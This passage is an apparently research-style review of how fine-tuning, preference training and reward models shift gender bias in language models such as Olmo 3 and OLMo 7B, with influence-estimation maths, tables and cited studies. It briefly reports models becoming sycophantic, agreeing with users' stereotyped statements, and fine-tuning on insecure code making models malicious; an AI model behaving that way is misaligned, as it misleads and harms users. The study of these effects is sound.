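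Olmo 3 almost certainly followed this practice. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT with the institute's own training code, Olmo-core, which can exclude prompt tokens from the loss, as described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). The best evidence comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which reports on a later model with the same number of Instruct SFT examples. Its token totals include "masked tokens (e.g. prompts)", and the differences it lists from Olmo 3's SFT set-up mainly concern how to divide the computation between processors. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2, also computed the SFT loss on assistant tokens only.

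The questions still affect training, because the model reads them before it predicts the answer. If a user writes "my husband is a carpenter", the answer will say "he". But the model already gives "he" a probability close to 1 after that question, so *p* and *d* are nearly equal and training on the example changes almost nothing. The examples that could change a model's defaults are those in which gender first appears in the answer, as when a user asks for a story about a carpenter and the answer names the carpenter Maria. The Dolci labels miss this kind of choice.

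The classifier may also have labelled some of these carpenters as men. Its options were the statements that the carpenter in the text is "male", "female" or "none". "The carpenter is none" is an odd sentence, so the classifier might label a worker "male" when the text doesn't state a gender. Gadhia and colleagues report an accuracy check for the classifier that labelled the model's stories, but not for this one.

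If the answers in Dolci-Instruct-SFT include many female engineers and doctors, the Olmo 3 data may not be puzzling, because the model may just have learned from those answers. Checking this would take little compute. Gadhia and colleagues ran the classifier on consumer graphics cards, and the same classifier could label the answers, preferably after it is checked against human labels.

Such a check should also cover the Think data, because the Instruct model's starting checkpoint was trained on it. The 7-billion-parameter model's Think set has another 2.27 million examples, including about 83,000 from WildChat and 223,000 instruction-following exercises built around personas, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Nobody has published a count of the workers who appear in these examples.

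### Other candidate explanations

A small number of stories could matter more than the millions of other examples, because the test has the model write stories about workers, while most of the Olmo 3 data are maths, code and puzzles. Counting gendered words is a poor way to estimate what a model learns from the stories in the data. A story usually establishes its hero's gender once and then repeats the same pronoun many times. The later pronouns are easy to predict, so the model learns little from them. A few thousand stories with female heroes might therefore change which gender the model gives workers by default without changing the total count much. This is plausible, but no study of Olmo has tested it.

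Another possibility is that Olmo 3 picked up the habits of the models that wrote the answers it trained on. Some of the Instruct answers come from GPT-4.1, and many of the Think answers come from two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. This explanation has the best indirect support, but the evidence doesn't include a measurement of the training answers themselves. GPT-4o, from the same company as GPT-4.1, wrote mostly about women in an earlier comparison of story-writing models. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that models picked up a bias when fine-tuned on innocuous-looking text written by a deliberately biased model, but not when fine-tuned on comparable neutral text. Commercial chatbots also show the same divide between professions and manual trades that OLMo 7B showed after tuning.

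Fairness examples might also generalise. A model that learns not to assume that an engineer is a man could start writing about female engineers, even if none of its examples contained one. The Think set has about 90,000 safety examples, 4% of the total, but these come from general collections on harmful requests and refusals. A model that learned to avoid stereotypes should split each job more evenly between men and women. In OLMo 7B, tuning made care and office work heavily female, which looks more like a general preference for women than an effect of fairness examples.

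Ettinger and colleagues came close to running an experiment that could separate these explanations. To choose the Think data, they trained models on a base set of 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category. The added category was safety data in one run, WildChat and OpenAssistant conversations in another, and the persona exercises in a third. They scored the models on maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. Asking the same models for stories about carpenters and nurses would show which category, if any, changes the share of characters who are women.

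Any added bias might also come mostly from the training method rather than the content of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, for matching people to jobs. Training a model to imitate another model's scores increased gender bias, but training the same base model to classify pairs as matching or not had no detectable effect. These models are not chatbots, so the result only suggests that the training method could matter in instruction tuning too.

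Tuning may also change how a model reacts to the test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that most of the models it tested often changed the pronouns they used when the prompt made clear that gender was the subject. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions the same hint about gender, but tuning trains a model to follow instructions, so the tuned version may respond more strongly to the hint. Part of the shift towards women could therefore come from better instruction following. A prompt that never mentions gender would be a simple way to test this.

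### Estimating the influence of one example

Audits describe what the data contain but leave readers to guess which parts matter. Influence estimation estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this directly, but with two million examples it would take two million training runs.

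The calculation starts with a measure of bias, *f*, that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. For occupational gender bias, *f* could be the log-odds of "she" against "he" after a set of story openings about engineers. A measure like the percentage of correct answers won't work, because it stays constant under tiny changes to the parameters and then jumps. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem for grammar by comparing the log-probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. Pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" would work here.

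Let *u* be the gradient of *f*, a list of numbers that shows how much *f* would change with each parameter. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on one training example, and *H* the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves around the trained parameters. With *N* training examples, the estimated change in *f* from removing the example is

*f*(without the example) − *f*(with it) ≈ (1/*N*) *u*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*

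The formula can be derived by assuming that training ends at a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. Removing one example leaves a gradient of −*g*/*N*. To reach the new minimum, the parameters must move by a Δ that cancels this gradient, so *H*Δ = *g*/*N* and Δ = *H*⁻¹*g*/*N*. Multiplying Δ by *u* gives the change in the bias measure. If this change is negative, the model would favour women less without the example, so the example was pushing it towards women.

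A toy model illustrates the formula. Its only parameter is the log-odds that a worker is female, and it is trained on 100 stories, of which 40 are about women. After training, the model's probability that a worker is female is *p* = 0.4. Here *u* = 1, *H* = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and for a story about a woman *g* = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The estimated effect of removing one such story is −0.6 / (100 × 0.24) = −0.025. The true effect is ln(39/60) − ln(40/60), or about −0.0253, which is very close to the estimate.

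The formula is less accurate for large groups of examples. Adding up the estimates for 20 of the stories about women gives a change in log-odds of −0.5, but removing all 20 would change the log-odds by −0.69. The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same, which is reasonable when one example is removed but increasingly inaccurate as more are removed.

### Making the calculation affordable

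A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. Researchers usually add a small constant, called damping, to keep the inverse stable. Dai and colleagues used this method and divided each score by a measure of the size of the example's gradient, so that a few examples with huge gradients wouldn't dominate the ranking.

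Another way to save memory is to compress the gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used random projection to reduce each example's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. They could then search all 365 million passages in the pre-training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. For examples with a prompt, they used only the gradient for the answer, which would avoid the problem with the Dolci labels.

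The most drastic simplification drops the Hessian and compares *u* with *g* directly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the gradients with a direction in the model's hidden states. Its "projection difference" measures how much further a training answer lies along that direction than the model's own answer to the same prompt. With a gender direction, this score would roughly measure the gap between *d* and *p*, and a high score would identify answers that are more female than the model's own. A version that needs even less compute skips the model's own answer, so it would also flag stories about women that the model would have written anyway.

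Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples with the standard influence calculation, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the fastest version. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, scoring the whole of Dolci-Instruct-SFT on the same hardware would take about 29 days with the standard calculation and 34 hours with the fastest version.

All these methods also assume that training ends at an exact minimum. Large models rarely stop at one, so even a perfect Hessian wouldn't give the true result of retraining. Dai and colleagues explain that the scores are better understood as measuring how the trained model would respond if an example had more or less weight.

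### Removing the flagged examples

The best test of influence scores is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changes more than after removing random ones. Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, with small models of 67 million parameters trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. For all 15 phenomena and in all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

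They also found that for 14 of the 15 phenomena, fewer than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon. In the five cases where they could make the comparison, removing the influential sentences that lacked the phenomenon did more damage than removing 60,000 that contained it. If gender works like grammar in this respect, the examples that shaped how a model describes engineers may not mention engineers, and an audit that searches for job titles would miss them.

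Kowal and colleagues ran a similar test on fine-tuning, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Half of each training set was harmless, and half contained material such as bad medical advice or insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated topics. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the malicious behaviour in every setting. This test is closer to SFT than the work on Wikipedia, but the researchers had added the harmful examples deliberately, and these made up half of the data. A gender bias that arises by accident from a few thousand answers would be harder to find.

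Repeating pre-training was impractical for Chang and colleagues, so they took a single extra training step on each flagged passage and measured how much it raised the probability of the fact. The passages their method found raised that probability more than those found by BM25, a standard search method that matches words. But BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the influential passages instead reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. The same could be true of gender, where a model might pick up a preference for certain first names from stories about people with no job.

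### How far the methods agree

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) comes closest to tracing occupational gender bias in this way, but it studies pre-training data. Isonuma and Titov trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight corpora, including Wikipedia, books and news. To measure the true influence of each corpus, they retrained the model without it and measured the loss on biased sentences from WinoBias. They compared the results with estimates from influence functions and from their own method, unlearning, which trains the model in reverse on one corpus and records how the loss on the test sentences changes. A faster variant unlearns the test sentences and records the change in loss on each corpus.

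The table shows how well the estimates correlated with the true influence on WinoBias.

| Method | Corpora of equal size | Corpora of different sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, first Hessian approximation (Arnoldi) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Influence functions, second Hessian approximation (LISSA) | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Unlearning each corpus | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Unlearning the test sentences | 0.81 | 0.28 |

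The second column is more relevant to instruction data, whose parts vary greatly in size. The Think set, for instance, has about 6,800 examples from OpenAssistant and 753,000 from its largest maths source. When corpora differed in size, no method had a correlation above 0.6 with the truth, and one did no better than chance.

Loss on a biased sentence is also a flawed measure of bias, because a corpus can lower it either by teaching the model a stereotype or by teaching it ordinary English. For example, removing Wikipedia might make every sentence less probable, stereotyped or not. A study of instruction data should subtract the loss on the same sentence with the other pronoun, which would remove most of this effect.

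*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), a more recent comparison, gives further reason for caution. It compares 12 ways of scoring examples, using seven models fine-tuned on five datasets, one of them the Tülu 3 instruction data for OLMo 2. Methods from different families, such as gradients and word overlap, agreed poorly, and agreement was sometimes weak even within a family. In one test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. For two gradient-based methods, only one of which used the Hessian, the prediction was right 56% of the time on the instruction data and 11 to 20 percentage points more often on the other datasets.

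This disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and one of the two could still be accurate. But a list of "the examples that made the model favour women" would depend heavily on which method was used, so it would need to be tested by retraining before anyone relied on it.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have used influence estimation to trace gender bias to instruction data. The nearest work on tuning concerns other behaviours. For example, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) traces a preference for long or flattering answers to particular human judgements.

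Such a study could use Olmo 3, since both SFT datasets and the checkpoints are public. A researcher could compute the influence of every answer on the log-odds of "she" for each of the 15 jobs. Because the formula is linear in *u*, averaging an answer's 15 scores gives its influence on the uniform shift. Subtracting its average score for typically male jobs from its average for typically female ones gives its influence on the gap between them. Answers might rank quite differently on these two measures. For example, stories about female engineers would tend to increase the uniform shift and reduce the gap.

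Retraining would take relatively little compute, at least for the Instruct stage. The SFT set for Olmo Hybrid, which has the same number of examples, contains 3.4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pre-training data. The researcher could train one copy without the flagged examples and another without random examples of similar length and type, then prompt both for the same stories. If the first copy's stories had clearly fewer women, the flagged examples would be part of the cause. If the two copies gave the same result, either the scores were wrong or the shift came from something nearly all the examples share, such as the chat format, which removing a small subset could not reveal.

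## Preference data, reward models and reinforcement learning

In preference training, a model learns from everything that separates the chosen answer from the rejected one, including differences the annotator never considered.

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a request for a portrait of an engineer. One lists what engineers do, and the other introduces Maria, who designs bridges and has just missed a deadline. The annotator picks the second because it is livelier. If the livelier answers to such prompts tend to be about women, the chosen answers will contain more women than the rejected ones, even if no annotator cares about gender. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, so it promotes "Maria" and "she" along with the livelier style.

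### The reward inside DPO

DPO starts from a reference model *π*₀, usually the SFT model, and trains a copy of it, *π*. For a prompt *x* with chosen answer *y*₁ and rejected answer *y*₂, the loss is

−ln *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)]

The function *σ* turns the difference into a probability, and the constant *β* controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. The quantity *r*, called the implicit reward, is positive for answers that training has made more likely than in the reference model and negative for answers it has made less likely.

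Now take two answers that differ only in the gender of the engineer, *F* for the woman and *M* for the man. Rearranging the definition of *r* gives

ln [*π*(*F*) / *π*(*M*)] = ln [*π*₀(*F*) / *π*₀(*M*)] + (*r*(*F*) − *r*(*M*)) / *β*

This has the form *t* = *a* + *k*·*b*, with the SFT model in place of the base model. If the reward difference is the same for every occupation, DPO produces a uniform shift and leaves *k* at 1. Occupations that the SFT model associates with men then stay at the male end of the list, however strongly the rewards favour women. *k* would change only if the reward difference varied between occupations, for example if the rewards favoured male carpenters and female nurses.

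A mild preference in the data can become a large one in the model. If raters prefer the response with a woman in 60% of the pairs that differ only in gender, the corresponding reward difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, this raises the log-odds of a woman by about 4.1, which multiplies the odds by 58. A model that made 30% of its engineers women would end up making 96% of them women. Real training stops long before this point, and few real pairs differ only in gender, so 96% is an upper limit for this example, not a forecast.

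The same equation describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, if training penalises the chatbot for drifting from the SFT model. In RLVR on checkable tasks, the reward doesn't depend on gender, so the last term is zero. This is consistent with the small and uncertain change at the RLVR step in Olmo 3.

### The UltraFeedback pairs

OLMo 7B Instruct was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, and its share of women rose in every sector. Thaler and colleagues looked for a cause by counting gendered words in the dataset. Male words were more common in both the chosen and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the chosen answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. If the imbalance is the gap between the male and female shares, 43.6% of the gendered words in chosen answers were female, against 39.8% in rejected ones. DPO on such pairs can therefore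 raise a model's share of women even though most gendered words in both sets of answers are male.

Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers contained more stereotypes than the chosen ones, and that training against them made the model less stereotypical. A difference in that direction fits the rise in women, but a move away from stereotypes wouldn't explain why DPO made healthcare support even more female.

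The gap is also weak evidence about cause. A single average each for the chosen and rejected answers doesn't show whether the extra female words describe workers or, say, characters in film summaries. Long stories repeat their pronouns, so a difference in length or style between the two sets of answers could also produce the gap. Nobody has trained OLMo on a version of UltraFeedback without the gap.

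In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored 27 models on pairs of Winogender sentences that differ only in the pronoun. One was Tulu 2 DPO 13B, which has a Llama 2 base but was trained on the same SFT mixture and preference dataset as OLMo 7B Instruct. Its implicit reward was higher for the female version in about 73% of pairs. Because the implicit reward measures the change from the SFT model, this suggests that DPO on UltraFeedback also pushed a model with a different base towards women.

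But other models trained on the dataset don't show the same preference. A Tulu 2.5 reward model trained on UltraFeedback favoured the female version in 54% of pairs, which is close to chance. UltraRM 13B, trained on UltraFeedback and other preference data, favoured it in only 23%. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine which gender a model favours. The training method, the starting model and the rest of the data seem to matter too.

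### Two opposite results from 2024

Two studies from 2024 compared models before and after preference training and reached opposite conclusions. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the studies remain useful because of this disagreement.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's models answer the same request differently when the user has a typically female name rather than a typically male one. Without knowing which answer went to which user, GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor would count. Because answers also vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed cases, in which Mary was advised to become a doctor and John a nurse. For gender, GPT-4o's ratings correlated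 at 0.86 with the average ratings of human judges.

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, one study compared four models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with their final versions. It used 19 sets of requests, including career advice, cover letters, performance reviews and stories. Stereotype ratings were lower for the final models in every set, and typically fell to about a fifth of their level after SFT. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole drop, since the final versions might also include other measures against bias.

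Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, had more control because they trained their own models, starting from three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, and from Llama 7B. They ran SFT on the chosen answers from about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. From each SFT model, they then trained one version with DPO and another with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly at the SFT step.

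Li and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to agree with users (sycophancy) because the data reward helpfulness. This is plausible, but the test can't show whether a model agrees out of sycophancy or because it has learned the stereotypes. Adding the opposite of each statement would help, since a sycophantic model would agree with both. The low score before SFT is also a doubtful baseline, because a base model often fails to answer a question at all, and the test counts any answer that is neither yes nor no as unbiased.

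The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies cover different training steps. Eloundou and colleagues began with models that had already been through SFT, while most of the increase that Li and colleagues found happened before that point. The studies also measured different behaviour, so a model could do well on either test and badly on the other. For example, a model that agrees with every statement but gives Mary and John identical career advice would get the worst possible score on the agreement test and a perfect score on the name test.

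Neither test measures which gender a model gives its characters when nobody mentions one. A chatbot that made every engineer in its stories a woman, for both Mary and John, would show no bias on the name test. The user's name did have one small effect on the stories. When GPT-4o compared stories by GPT-4o mini, it picked the story for the user with the female name as more likely to have a female main character 52.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

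### Four base models and one set of preferences

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) studies harms to transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people rather than occupational bias, but its design separates the effects of SFT and DPO unusually well. It tests two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama, each in four versions: the base model, the SFT model, a DPO model trained directly from the base, and a DPO model trained from the SFT version. All the DPO models used the same three preference datasets, with *β* at 0.1.

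The models continued prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier labelled how favourably each continuation presented the person. The table shows the percentage of negative continuations for gender-diverse people minus the percentage for men and women whose identities fit the binary.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO from base | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
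| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO from the base model clearly reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and increased it in Llama 13B. In all four models, the gap was larger when DPO followed SFT than with DPO alone. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that the result of DPO depends heavily on the reference model, as one would expect from the equation for the implicit reward.

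The last column also suggests that the shared tuning pulled all four models to a similar level. The base models differed by up to 10.9 points, but after SFT and DPO they were within 2.5 points of each other. If tuning had only preserved or exaggerated each base model's bias, Llama 13B should still have had by far the smallest gap. Four models are too few to be sure, and the common level could come from a shared style of writing rather than from particular examples. Still, this is some of the better evidence that tuning can overwrite differences between base models.

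The preference datasets contained few relevant examples. Ovalle and colleagues searched for terms such as "transgender" and found 1,043 examples in SHP (which comes from Reddit), 250 in Anthropic's dataset and 12 in OpenAssistant's. Some of the Reddit examples were arguments about transgender athletes. They also found insults and other harmful material included to demonstrate refusals. They suspect that SFT on chosen answers alone can teach a model such material, because the training leaves out the rejected answers, which show what to avoid. They did not test this by changing the data.

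They also measured the implicit reward directly. They took stigmatising sentences, such as one calling a group unfit for professional work, and inserted either a gender-diverse or a binary group. In seven of the eight DPO models, the implicit reward was higher for the gender-diverse version in clearly more than half of the pairs. The rate was 74% for Llama 13B with DPO alone and 92% with SFT first. Since the reward subtracts the reference model's own preference, DPO seems to have added bias beyond what it inherited.

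That conclusion needs one more control, because every sentence in the test was negative and DPO might have made words like "transgender" more likely in any sentence. Comparing the rewards for flattering sentences about the same groups would show whether it did. A similar test for jobs would be easy to build. The log-ratio for "she" minus the log-ratio for "he" after "the engineer said that" shows how far preference training moved the model's default pronoun for engineers. Repeating this over many jobs would distinguish a uniform shift towards one pronoun from a change in how much the pronoun preference differs between jobs.

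### Changing the preference data and the base model

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) varied both the preference dataset and the base model, but studied dialect and race. Their models read tweets in African American English or Standard American English and completed a sentence about the writer. The score for each job or personality trait is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after African American English to its probability after Standard American English, averaged over tweets and prompts. A positive score means the model links the job or trait more strongly with African American English.

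Researchers trained Llama 3 8B with three different methods, and with DPO on preference data from Anthropic, Peking University and the OLMo project. The pattern of links between dialect and traits stayed much the same throughout. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which it also largely kept. When the tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning, almost every model linked African American English with less prestigious jobs, both before and after training. On this evidence, the base model matters more than the choice of preference data.

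One comparison, however, is consistent with the idea that the content of preference data can move a whole list of occupations in one direction. The researchers had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 of Anthropic's examples into African American English, then trained Llama 3 on the translation, on an even mixture, or on the original. For tweets matched in meaning, the average score for jobs changed by −0.02 with the original, +0.14 with the mixture and +0.19 with the translation. The method and base model stayed the same, and the shift was larger when more of the data was in the dialect. But the translation covered only part of the dataset, so the amount of data may have differed too, and the scores for traits on the same tweets didn't follow this order.

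Running SFT before DPO made the associations harder to change. The standard deviation of the changes across jobs, measured on the matched tweets, was 0.074 with DPO alone and 0.009 with SFT first, so DPO after SFT moved all the jobs by nearly the same amount. If gender behaves like dialect, preference training should mostly shift every job towards one gender without changing their order. The OLMo 7B results partly fit this prediction, since DPO raised women's share in every sector, but by quite different amounts.

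The comparison with gender has limits. The model reads text written in a dialect, so this test is more like recommending jobs to men and women than choosing a pronoun for a carpenter. Preference data for chatbots often mention men and women but probably contain little African American English, which may be why the ordinary datasets had so little effect. Barnhart and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more tuning, lost the base model's pattern but gained a new one in which most traits were associated with Standard American English.

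### What reward models prefer

Ghazaryan and Dönmez looked closely at five reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Their Winogender test used 240 pairs. StereoSet gives a context followed by a stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentence, and has separate categories for gender and professions. The percentages below come from the published log-odds.

| Reward model | Prefers the female version (Winogender) | Prefers the gender stereotype (StereoSet) | Prefers the stereotype about a profession (StereoSet) |
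|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 27% | 64% | 58% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 51% | 67% | 61% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 47% | 63% | 61% |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Eurus 7B | 65% | 64% | 60% |

On Winogender, the models differed even in the direction of their bias. Skywork preferred the male pronoun for roughly three quarters of the occupations, while Eurus and InternLM2 leaned female. On StereoSet, four of the five clearly preferred gender stereotypes. The two benchmarks also differed in this way across all 16 dedicated reward models in the study. Twelve significantly preferred the gender stereotype on StereoSet and none preferred the reverse, whereas on Winogender six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear lean.

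Winogender and StereoSet may measure different things, although Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat them as conflicting tests of the same bias. The Winogender score averages over occupations, so it detects a general lean towards one gender, which would become a uniform shift in the chatbot. StereoSet detects a preference for what is typical, which is closer to the gradient. ArmoRM shows no lean on Winogender and the strongest gender stereotypes on StereoSet, so on this reading it would have no uniform shift and a steep gradient. This reading is tentative because StereoSet's gender items cover more than jobs and its profession items cover more than gender.

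The Winogender figures are also sensitive to small changes in how the test is run. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence raised Skywork's preference for the female version from 27% to 39%. Scoring the same inputs in a different batch size changed between 2% and 20% of the decisions. The study included no chatbots trained with these reward models, so it doesn't show how much of a preference would carry over to a chatbot's answers.

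### The reward model's own base

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model's preferences may come from that base model as well as from the preference data. For race and religion, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the base model's family was a better predictor of stereotype avoidance than a high RewardBench score. They found no such regularity in the direction of gender bias on Winogender, and they think that direction depends largely on the individual training run. For example, the reward models Skywork and INF-ORM both have Llama 3.1 bases, and INF-ORM's preference data derive from Skywork's, yet one strongly prefers male pronouns and the other has little preference either way.

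Stronger evidence of inheritance comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which studied values rather than gender. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings.

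*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found nearly the opposite for gender. It measured how short prefixes mentioning a gender or race changed reward models' choices. Before preference training, each base model had a different pattern of preferences. After training on SHP, the Reddit dataset, the patterns were similar, and the models consistently favoured "woman" over the other gender prefixes. The paper concludes that the bias came mainly from training rather than from the base models. However, the untrained models chose by answering a prompt, while the trained ones gave scores, so some of the variation before training may reflect how poorly base models follow such prompts.

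Both results could hold if a reward model learns its preferences from the data where the data contain a consistent pattern, and otherwise keeps those of its base model. Few preference pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model's preference survives. Reddit users' votes may well correlate with the gender of the people in a post, which would teach every model the same preference. If this is right, a developer can't tell from the base model alone which gender a reward model will favor for engineers. That depends on whether the chosen answers link engineers with one gender more often than the rejected answers do, and hardly anyone has counted this outside UltraFeedback.

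## Experiments that edit the fine-tuning data

The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning data affect a model's bias is to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. Researchers first did this with classifiers, which sort texts into fixed categories. The fine-tuning data affected bias more than the base model did, but balancing the numbers of men and women in the data had almost no effect. In later experiments with models that generate text, a few hundred well-chosen examples could greatly change how a model described workers, but those examples were very different from ordinary instruction data.

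### The bias transfer hypothesis

Before chatbots became common, developers usually fine-tuned a pre-trained model such as BERT or RoBERTa for a single task, like flagging abusive comments. Many researchers warned that the model would carry stereotypes from its pre-training corpus into that task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) called this the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. In a weaker version, the harm from a fine-tuned model depends mostly on its pre-trained base.

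Their main test used RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, and more than 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The model had to predict each person's occupation from a biography without its pronouns. For each occupation, Steed and colleagues computed the true positive rate, the fraction of its workers that the model classified correctly, separately for people whose biographies had used "she" and "he". The bias is the ratio

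*R* = (true positive rate for "she") / (true positive rate for "he")

A ratio of 1 means the model correctly labels women and men in that occupation at the same rate. Male surgeons were 1.3 times as likely as female ones to get the right label, so *R* for surgeons was about 0.77. An employer who used such a classifier to find surgeons would overlook a larger share of the women than of the men.

Steed and colleagues then altered either the base model or the fine-tuning data, and compared the new ratios with the original ones across occupations.

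| Change | Correlation with the original ratios |
|---|---|
| No pre-training (random starting weights) | 0.93 |
| Uniform random noise in the base model's word embeddings | 0.67 |
| Gaussian random noise in the base model's word embeddings | 0.90 |
| Strong debiasing of the base model's embeddings | 0.96 |
| Equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation | 0.94 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. A model with random starting weights has no stereotypes from pre-training, but it still learned nearly the same pattern of bias from the biographies alone. Its accuracy was 80.4%, against 86.3% for the pre-trained model, so pre-training improved accuracy but had little effect on the pattern of bias.

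The sizes of the biases, which the correlations don't measure, also stayed much the same. For example, debiasing the embeddings reduced the base model's pronoun preferences, but male surgeons kept their 1.3-fold advantage.

### Base-model bias against the share of women

To compare the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across occupations:

ln *R* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*u* + *β*₂*π* + (a term for the sentence template)

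Here *u* is the base model's bias, measured by how much more probable "she" is than "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", adjusted for each pronoun's probability when the occupation is hidden. *π* is the share of that occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data that use "she". For the ordinary pre-trained model, *β*₁ was −0.068 and *β*₂ was 0.485.

The coefficients have different units, so their sizes alone don't show which source matters more. For example, if women write 80% of the biographies in one occupation and 20% in another, the regression predicts a ratio 1.34 times as high in the first (e^(0.6 × 0.485)). If the base model's odds of "she" are 2.7 times as high for one occupation as for another, a difference of 1 in *u*, the predicted ratio is about 7% lower in the first. Adding *π* to the regression also raised the proportion of variation it explained from 3% to 50%.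 The base model's bias correlated with the final bias (0.43), but mainly because both reflect which jobs women do.

Steed and colleagues also measured the model's pronoun preferences after fine-tuning, which is closer to the tests used on chatbots. They report that the fine-tuning data explained these preferences almost entirely. They estimated the influence of the earlier preferences, which corresponds to *k* in *t* = *a* + *k*·*b* + *e*, at 0.046. But the standard error was 0.575, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.2. That range includes both 0, which would mean fine-tuning overwrites the base model's preferences, and 1, which would mean it preserves them in full.

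### Why equal numbers didn't help

Steed and colleagues discarded biographies of the majority gender until each occupation had as many women as men, and the bias barely changed. So although the share of women in the data predicts the bias, it is not the direct cause.

One possible reason is that men and women in the same job describe themselves differently. Suppose half of the nurses and half of the surgeons in the data are women, and 20% of the female nurses but 5% of the female surgeons mention being a mother. The word "mother" then still makes "nurse" four times as likely relative to "surgeon". The model may therefore mislabel a surgeon who mentions being a mother as a nurse, an error that doesn't affect male surgeons. Steed and colleagues give a similar but more general explanation, that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences in which they occur.

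Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. They again found that the fine-tuning data had the larger coefficient and that resampling didn't help. They then searched BERT's embeddings for words that were close to "he" or "she" and frequent in the biographies, checked by hand that these related to gender, and deleted the top 75. After training on the edited biographies, the pre-trained model was less biased in every occupation. A second method, which chose words by their position along a gender direction in an older set of word embeddings, worked about as well.

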